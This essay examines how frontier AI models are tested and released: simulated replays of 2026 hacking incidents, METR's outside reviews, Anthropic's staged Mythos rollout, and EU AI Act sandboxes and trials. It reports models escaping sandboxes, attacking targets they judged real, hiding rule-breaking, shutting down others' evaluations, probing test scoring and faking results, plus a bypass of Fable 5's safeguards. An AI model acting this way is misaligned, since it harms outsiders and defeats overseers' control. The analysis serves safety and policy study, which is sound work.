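Evaluators can recover some of the lost realism by having a second model simulate the outside world. When the agent under test issues a command, the second model writes a plausible response, such as the contents of a file or a reply from a website, and no computer runs the command. The agent reads the response and chooses its next action.

Researchers can use this method for experiments that would be irresponsible on a live network. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in scenarios based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model tried to leave its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same scenarios. The result supports the idea that flawed training environments contribute to such behaviour,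 but it can't show how much they contributed to any of the real incidents.

A related method, which can show what a single live run can't, is to restart a recorded run partway through many times, sometimes after changing what the model can see. In one of the July incidents, an internal Anthropic model had stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real, which Anthropic at first treated as an encouraging sign. When researchers restarted the run, the model usually continued, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. They also found that making the environment look more real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

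Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. In a replica of a capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If the targets had been real, they might have stopped, or they might have reasoned the same way, as Mythos 5 did in July.

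In AISI's own replicas, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos 5 directly whether an attack would harm real people (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often attacked even when it had answered yes. They found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. That is sensible, because a model that uses weak arguments to decide that a test is fake could use them to decide that a real network is fake.

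Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over why newer models did better in replays of the AISI incident. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Both could be true, and more replays won't settle the question unless researchers can make them much harder to distinguish from real use.

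Simulated replays are also a poor way to measure hacking ability. When a model makes up a server's responses, they may differ from what a real server would do, so the test may count an impossible attack as a success or a working one as a failure. A sandbox running real software doesn't have this problem. Replays also start from known dangers, as do the reconstructed crashes that driverless car companies use. They can therefore replace open internet access for studying how models behave in known situations, but not for measuring what models can do or finding new kinds of failure.

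### The arguments over continuing

Evaluators argue that someone has to find these behaviours before more people depend on the models. AISI says this is the purpose of its work. The incident revealed a kind of sustained deception that AISI had not previously seen from a model in the real world without specific prompting. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. If AISI stopped testing, governments would have to rely more on the companies' own results or wait for evidence from real attacks.

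Governments seem to agree that the tests should go on. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models in August, weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's position is more fragile because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so a company that considered AISI's tests too risky could withhold its next model.

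The critics are mostly concerned with how companies build and test such models. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to control them and that future failures will do more damage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Adler wants predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, instead of each company deciding what to do after an accident. The Record reports that the incidents also raised questions about who is liable and when companies must disclose what happened.

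The people affected had not agreed to take part in a test either. Active Site needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee before novices could work with a harmless virus, whereas AISI had given agents internet access by default. The harm was limited this time, but as models get better at hacking, the expected harm from similar accidents rises even if they become no more frequent.

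This is a good argument against giving a model open internet access with its classifiers off, but a much weaker one against turning them off inside a well-tested sandbox. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI's test could not have reached outsiders in the same way without the access AISI had granted. But OpenAI's case shows that an evaluator can intend to isolate a capable model and still fail. For the strongest models, evaluators therefore need to put some of their effort into testing the sandbox before they can measure the model's performance.

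### Outside reviews and shared rules

All three organisations arranged for METR to investigate. The OpenAI review came out on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, worked with Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, about ten times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on their whole agent leaderboard. OpenAI had first concluded that its models were trying to obtain the test's answers, but the reviewers concluded that the models mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the scoring worked.

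Under the agreed scope, the reviewers studied how the agents behaved, mostly over one week in July. They did not assess earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Their review is therefore a useful check on OpenAI's account of the models' behaviour, but it does not show whether the company's new defences are adequate.

METR has broader access for its Anthropic review, including to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this access as similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. On 9 September, Anthropic announced an initial eight-week agreement with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Its review of the AISI incident was still to come in late October, according to XenoSpectrum,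 and no result seems to be public yet.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report was a separate project. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report and was written without the newer access.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and routinely let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To find the causes, those researchers would need to run the models and examine training data, which requires far more access than reading a company's summary.

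Shared rules for testing are at an early stage. Irregular said in August that it was preparing a white paper on containment. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements. The most concrete government guidance since September is Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November. It tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to limit the agent's permissions, to use credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to practise shutting the test down. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

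## Claude Mythos Preview: releasing a model in stages

Even a secure sandbox can't show what happens when thousands of people use a model for their own purposes. Developers can learn this gradually by releasing a model in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations. Two months later, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards.

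OpenAI had released GPT-2, a model that continued a text plausibly, in stages in 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. Two larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse, tested how credible readers found the output and worked on software to detect it. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. By August, however, two researchers from Brown University had published their own replica of the full model, so withholding the original achieved little after that. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi considers OpenAI's caution reasonable for its time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

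Anyone could download each version of GPT-2, and OpenAI couldn't take it back. Anthropic instead controlled who could use Mythos and kept the model on servers so that it could withdraw access.

### How large each stage should be

Suppose a model does serious damage once in every 5,000 uses. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^n:

| Uses in the stage | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
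|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 2 |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 200 |

A developer that goes straight from 1,000 uses to a million will probably find the problem only in the larger stage, which could produce 200 failures. A stage of 10,000 uses in between would probably reveal it after one or two failures.

The same arithmetic limits how fast the stages can safely grow. By the rule of three, n uses without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3/n. If the next stage has g times as many uses, that rate would produce

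gn × 3/n = 3g failures

A tenfold expansion therefore risks about 30 failures and a doubling about 6, whatever the number of uses so far. But going from 1,000 uses to a billion takes six tenfold steps or 20 doublings, so at a month per step, doubling would delay the full release by more than a year.

A developer can avoid most of these failures if it notices the first one and stops. If its monitoring catches only one failure in five, the chance of noticing the problem within 10,000 uses drops from 86% to 33%. Monitoring also has to get faster as the stages grow, because at a million uses a day, a week's delay in reporting the problem allows 1,400 more failures.

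### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before any outside customer did. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough about the model's abilities to require, for the first time, a 24-hour review before wide internal use. Reviewers ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. They found no evidence that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic opened an early version to staff on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model.

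The worst behaviour appeared only after the review. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to a researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's. In rare cases it tried to hide that it had broken a rule.

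Anthropic later worked out why the review had missed this. Its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and the 24-hour limit encouraged reviewers to look for blatant failures. The small group with access also gave the model less varied tasks than the whole staff later did. Cover-ups were also rare. Monitoring of internal use found clear ones in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Even at a rate of one in a million, 100,000 ordinary transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of including a cover-up, and a 95% chance would require three million.

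The internal stage was useful, since Anthropic changed the training several times in response and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. Anthropic also urged outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. But it admits it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it deployed them, and the posts on public websites show that internal use can affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic made the deployment decision by itself, without the ethics board approval that a phase 1 drug trial would have needed.

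### From fifty organisations to two hundred

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff | Monitoring, after a 24-hour review |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Cybersecurity work only |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and existing partners (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 blocks dangerous topics; Anthropic keeps data for 30 days |
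| 12 June | No customers (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | US export controls |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5); some US organisations (Mythos 5) | Stricter filter on Fable 5 |

The first stage of release outside Anthropic was Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

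Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) says that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. Security experts had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

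This stage showed that the model was useful for defence and that the bottleneck was human capacity to check and fix flaws. It revealed little about misuse, because Anthropic had chosen partners who wanted to protect their own software, and even a million uses by them might include no attempted attack. Anthropic therefore planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model, where ordinary users would encounter them without having access to Mythos.

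Anthropic also did not fully control who was in the test group. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, having gained access partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. A restricted release protects the public only if it keeps unauthorised users out, though this group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

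### The public release and the recall

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months.

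The two June statements are easier to reconcile if Anthropic gave up on making the safeguards precise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but classifiers on Fable 5 send requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the redirected requests were harmless. Redirecting requests also made it less risky to expand access from about 200 organisations to the general public, because people asking about the most dangerous topics would mostly be using a model that was already available.

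Before the release, testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Deliberate attacks like these reveal more about misuse than the same number of ordinary requests would. Testers still can't use them to calculate a failure rate for the public release, because one successful attacker can publish a method for everyone else to use.

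Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Anthropic couldn't check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit.

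Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that a standard requiring recall in such cases would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get, and withdrawing both models was disproportionate.

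The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

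Unlike the investigators in a drug trial, Anthropic and the government had no agreed rule for when to stop. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. This scale would be more useful if the parties also agreed on what score should trigger a suspension.

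Some harms would appear too late for any such rule. An attacker could use the model to find a flaw in June and exploit it in December. Anthropic requires data for models of this class to be kept for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread across many requests, but it deletes almost all of it afterward. Even if investigators later traced an attack to the model, the relevant records might be gone. Suspending access also can't recover stolen data or stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw they already know about.

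### How much better Mythos was

Restricting Mythos Preview made sense only if it could do substantially more damage than models already available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. These benchmarks mostly measure the ability to exploit a flaw, where Epoch AI considers the advance clear.

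The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations that used the model, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 average, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, which is heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this area may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

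AISI, which had independent access, also found a significant improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the largest gains on simulated attacks with many steps. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who suspected hype because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves. AISI's results partly answer that critic. Most researchers still couldn't evaluate the model, but Anthropic isn't the only source of evidence for the central claim about exploitation.

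### Did the restriction give defenders useful time?

The nine weeks between the first stage of outside access and the public release helped organisations that could fix their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Volunteer maintainers, who were struggling to keep up with the reports, benefited less. Nine weeks is also shorter than the 90 days usually allowed for fixing a flaw before disclosure.

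Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its data, and that other models find vulnerabilities just as well. The low number of patches is a problem, though many of the reports were recent. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is reasonable, since publishing them would help attackers. The last objection fits the curl result, but it doesn't address Mythos Preview's greater skill at exploiting vulnerabilities.

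Fable 5's safeguards extended the head start past June, but its length depended more on when a rival would release a model with similar abilities and no such safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, giving a head start of about 8 to 14 months from April. That estimate may have been optimistic, because OpenAI's models could already break into Hugging Face in July.

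OpenAI restricted access differently. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions by verifying their identity. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and offered vetted defenders a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Critics of Anthropic's caution noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI explains that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, while others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. It estimates that GPT-5.5 is only about three months ahead of the trend, so its public release is weak evidence that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview in the same way.

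Anthropic's approach now looks more like OpenAI's. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing members are moving to one of these levels.

### Who paid for the delay

The organisations outside the programme had the strongest complaint. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the organisations it was adding, which makes its choices hard to judge. Favouring widely used software was sensible, since a fix to a browser or operating system also protects people who never had access, but a small hospital with its own outdated software gained much less.

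The restriction may also have been good marketing. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* notes that the June expansion followed a confidential filing to sell shares to the public and a $65 billion funding round. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* acknowledges this suspicion but considers the split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reasonable. The danger could be real even if Anthropic had a commercial motive, and the company also gave up public sales of its best model for nine weeks.

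The delay was short for ordinary users, but some drawbacks continued after the release. Customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June, and businesses had to accept the new data retention. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn conceded the safeguards would block harmless requests at first. If 5% of sessions trigger them, that is 50,000 sessions in every million, though some of those include requests the safeguards should stop.

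Biologists were among those who lost the most. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5 made parts of the company's own drug-design work about ten times faster, but it initially planned to let only a few outside researchers use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards. Other researchers had to use Opus 4.8 for most of that work, even when their questions were harmless.

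## The EU AI Act: legal rules for sandboxes and real-world trials

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview and on what conditions. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets some such conditions by law. The Act bans a few uses of AI, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A company can test such a system on real people before selling it, either in a regulatory sandbox supervised by an authority or in a trial it runs itself with an authority's permission.

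The EU changed the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) sets out the new timetable for sandboxes and high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies |
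|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Wider rules on real-world trials |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a working sandbox (a year later than first planned) |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

### What each route offers

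To enter a sandbox, a company agrees on a plan with the authority, which then advises it on risks and how to meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 57 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), the authority can suspend testing if a serious risk can't be reduced enough. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. The bodies that later check the product must take this report "positively into account", but it doesn't certify that the product complies.

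A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act. This protection has limited value because most of the Act's requirements apply only once a product is on the market. The same protection covers fines under data protection law if the data protection authority helped supervise the project and gave guidance. It matters more there because data protection law applies as soon as a developer handles personal data. Article 59 also lets some sandbox projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest, such as public health or transport, so a commercial hiring tool wouldn't normally qualify.

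Articles 60 and 61 cover trials outside a sandbox. The authority approves and can inspect such a trial but has no duty to advise the company. The company's main benefit is that the trial doesn't count as putting the system on the market, so the system doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements first.

Until 2026 this route was open only to the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The amendments added AI in products such as medical devices, although existing laws on testing those products still apply. For cars and aircraft, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow trials. Unlike Article 60, it doesn't require companies to register the trial in an EU database. It also drops the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which a driverless car couldn't meet because a collision can't be reversed. Article 60a still requires consent,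 but only from the "subjects" of a test, whom the Act defines as people who participate in it. It is doubtful whether that includes a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car.

### A trial of a tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company wants to test a tool that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs at a large employer. The company first writes a plan covering the trial's aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring. One aim might be to find out whether the tool wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. If the true rates are 15% and 10%, the formula for comparing two death rates in drug trials gives

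7.85 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 680 qualified people of each sex

If one applicant in four is qualified and half are women, the trial needs about 5,500 applicants. Recruiters must also judge every application before they see the tool's ranking, or nobody will know which rejections were wrong. At ten minutes per application, this takes more than 900 hours.

The company sends the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale. Under Article 60 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*), the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, unless national law requires explicit approval. The company then registers the trial in an EU database. It also signs an agreement with the employer on who is responsible for what.

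The trial may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. If 500 applicants a month agree to take part, reaching 5,500 takes 11 months, just within the limit. But if the tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, detecting that smaller difference takes about 31,000 applicants, or five years at this employer. The company would then have to recruit more employers or enter a sandbox, where the authority can waive the time limit.

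Each applicant must give informed consent before taking part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what the company must explain, including the purpose of the trial, how long it lasts, and how to ask for the tool's decision to be reversed or disregarded. Applicants can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage. Someone who badly wants the job may still suspect that refusing will count against them. The employer can reduce this pressure by keeping recruiters from learning who refused. Article 61 has no equivalent of the opt-out used in the MASAI breast screening trial, so the results may be skewed if the people with most to fear from automated screening don't consent.

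The Act also requires "appropriate" protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. The easiest way to protect disabled applicants is to leave them out, but then the trial can't show whether the tool treats them fairly. It would be better to include them and have a recruiter check each of their results.

Hiring decisions can be hard to reverse, because an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected in January can't get the job in March if someone else has already started. The employer could instead let the tool add people to the interview list but never remove anyone. Because recruiters have already judged every application, the company would still learn whom the tool would have rejected. But unlike MASAI, the trial would save no work while it was running. It could also affect people who refused to take part, because they would compete with extra candidates for the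 same jobs.

Qualified people from both the company and the employer must oversee the trial. The company has to report serious incidents to the authority, generally within 15 days, and suspend or end the trial if it can't quickly reduce the danger. A serious incident includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination. A bias of five percentage points won't be visible in any single rejection, so the plan should include interim checks of the totals, with a statistical correction for repeated checking.

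If the trial causes damage, the company is liable under ordinary EU and national law. A rejected applicant seeking compensation might still have trouble proving that the tool caused the damage.

### Compared with a drug trial

| | Screening tool under Article 60 | Drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Required | Required |
| Informed consent and right to withdraw | Required | Required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Required | Required |
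| Independent ethics review | Only if another law requires it | Required |
| Gradual increase in exposure | Not required | Usual |
| Comparison group | Not required | Usual in phase 3 |
| Independent monitoring board | Not required | Usual in large trials |
| Public register | Only if the company agrees | Usual |
| Successful trial needed before sale | No | Yes |

Approval by silence has a precedent in American drug trials, which can begin 30 days after the company files its plans if the FDA doesn't object. But an ethics board must also approve the trial before it begins. Hospitals and universities that help to test AI systems often have their own ethics boards, but a software company and a call-centre operator probably won't.

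Secrecy is a more serious weakness. The company tells the authority the trial's final outcome but doesn't have to publish it, so another company could repeat a trial that has already shown a similar tool to be biased. A public summary of each trial would take very little work and could spare later applicants a pointless experiment.

The last row of the table matters most for how often companies will use Article 60. After December 2027, the maker of a hiring tool can check its own compliance and start selling without any real-world trial. Before then, it doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. To avoid asking applicants for consent, a company can test the tool on old applications and then launch it. The Act therefore places more requirements on a company that runs a careful trial than on one that skips it.

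### Who has used the sandboxes and what they cost

Few AI sandboxes had opened by the original 2026 deadline. Spain launched the EU's first pilot in 2022, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025). In 2025 it chose 12 high-risk systems to take part. The participants mainly practised meeting the Act's requirements, and the Spanish authorities used the lessons to write guides for other companies. Denmark also has a working sandbox. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a simulated sandbox in *AI regulatory sandboxes* and is taking part in a European pilot called EUSAiR.

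The European Commission also has to set common rules for how sandboxes work. These were still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them (EDPS, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that the draft makes sandboxes free for small companies and lets authorities recover costs from larger ones.

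Few AI projects have been completed, so most of the evidence comes from finance, where regulators have run sandboxes for about a decade. Economists led by Giulio Cornelli found that companies entering Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. Investors may have valued the regulator's attention, or the regulator may have picked promising companies, though the study tried to account for that selection. Tests in the 73 financial sandboxes examined by the World Bank lasted from three months to two years, and more than two-thirds took at least a year, so a sandbox is unlikely to be a quick way to market. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites the World Bank's warning that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

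None of these findings concerns safety. To measure safety, researchers would have to compare failures in products that went through a sandbox with failures in similar products that didn't. The annual reports that authorities must publish could help if they describe incidents consistently.

The official cost estimates cover compliance with the Act but not the cost of a trial. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. Together that is 5% to 9% of the system's value. A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for development and testing) would need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is only about €4,000 to €7,000 per product for a company with 50 products, but a start-up with a single product would pay more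 than the product is worth.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used these figures to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, and that a small business using one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the think tank had reached its total by applying the cost of high-risk systems to far too much of the AI market, and that many companies already have quality management systems. Both objections are sound, but a new company would still have to set one up.

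The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized companies without ties to other businesses meet some of the quality management rules in a simplified way. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that such changes are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. For hiring tools, postponing the requirements by 16 months may well save companies more than simpler paperwork does, but more applicants will encounter tools that nobody has checked against the requirements.

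### British and American schemes

The EU's sandboxes mostly offer advice, as does the British medicines regulator's AI Airlock. In the Airlock, makers of medical AI work with the regulator on problems such as how to test software that writes parts of a radiology report. Other British and American schemes already suspend rules or propose to do so.

| Scheme | Who can relax which rules | What participants must report | Status |
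|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock (UK) | Nobody; medical device law still applies | Findings, which the regulator summarises in public reports | Began in 2024; seven products chosen for a second round in 2025 |
| AI Growth Lab (UK) | The government or regulators could temporarily change or switch off selected rules | Whatever each licence requires | Proposed in October 2025 |
| SANDBOX Act (US) | The White House science office could waive federal agencies' rules for two years at a time, up to ten | Harmful incidents, within 72 hours | Bill introduced in September 2025 |
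| Texas | A state agency can admit companies for up to three years, with relief from some state laws | Quarterly reports on performance and risks | In force since January 2026 |
| Utah | The state's AI office can agree exemptions or lower penalties with a company | Set in each agreement | In force since 2024 |

According to IAPP, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports sandboxes throughout the United States. IAPP's 2025 survey lists Delaware's sandbox as approved and Oklahoma's as proposed.

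A waiver can make a test much cheaper if an outdated rule is the main obstacle. For example, a rule that a human must sign every document might prevent any test of software that completes the whole task. But some rules are expensive to follow because they protect people, and waiving those saves the company money by shifting risk to the public. The British proposal tries to address this by barring waivers of certain protections, including consumer safety and workers' rights. The American bill would give the final say to an office that also promotes AI, which makes the bill's 72-hour reporting rule even more important.

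### Limits for general-purpose models

The EU's two routes suit a product with a defined purpose, such as ranking job applicants. A general-purpose model like Claude or GPT has thousands of uses, and testing one use shows little about the others. Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, so a company could use it to test a hiring tool built on a chatbot's model, but not to run a general trial of the chatbot. The developer might also replace the model before the hiring tool's trial ended.

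The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, to open its own sandbox. This sandbox could admit most systems that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds on someone else's model would normally go to a national sandbox. The AI Office could use its sandbox to supervise a staged release. For instance, it could agree with the developer in advance on what would stop the expansion. Nobody had made such an agreement for Fable 5. But developers don't have to enter a sandbox, and users who volunteer for a supervised trial are unlikely to include many attackers.

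Most testing of new models happens before release and falls outside the Act. Article 2(8), quoted by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research and testing on systems and models that aren't yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The cybersecurity tests of July 2026 show that this distinction can be awkward. OpenAI meant to run its test in isolation, so a similar test in Europe would probably have started outside the Act, and nobody would have asked for the consent of the people it ended up affecting. The Act does require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but these duties don't include getting approval before each test.

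Companies can't avoid the Act by calling a released product experimental. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that a free "beta" version can still count as being on the market. Users of the beta then have whatever protection the Act gives customers, but not the consent form or the right to withdraw that they would have in a trial.

### The dispute over experiments on the public

Supporters of sandboxes argue that supervised trials make learning easier for both developers and regulators. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI*, the legal scholar Jon Truby and colleagues say that direct contact between the two speeds up testing and teaches regulators about the product. They also want to postpone questions of liability until after successful testing, because holding developers liable for every harm, however careful they were, could effectively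 ban systems that are hard to test. This second proposal is hard to defend, because if developers didn't have to pay for harm during a trial, the people in the trial would bear the cost, and developers would have less reason to keep the trial small. Compulsory insurance would protect small companies from ruin and still compensate anyone they hurt.

Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, writes that sandboxes can also show which rules need simplifying, and hopes they will build a shared European culture of innovation. EU governments took a step in this direction on 4 December 2026 by agreeing a non-binding recommendation that sets out common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the principles call for procedures to stop harmful experiments and for guidance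 on collecting the results.

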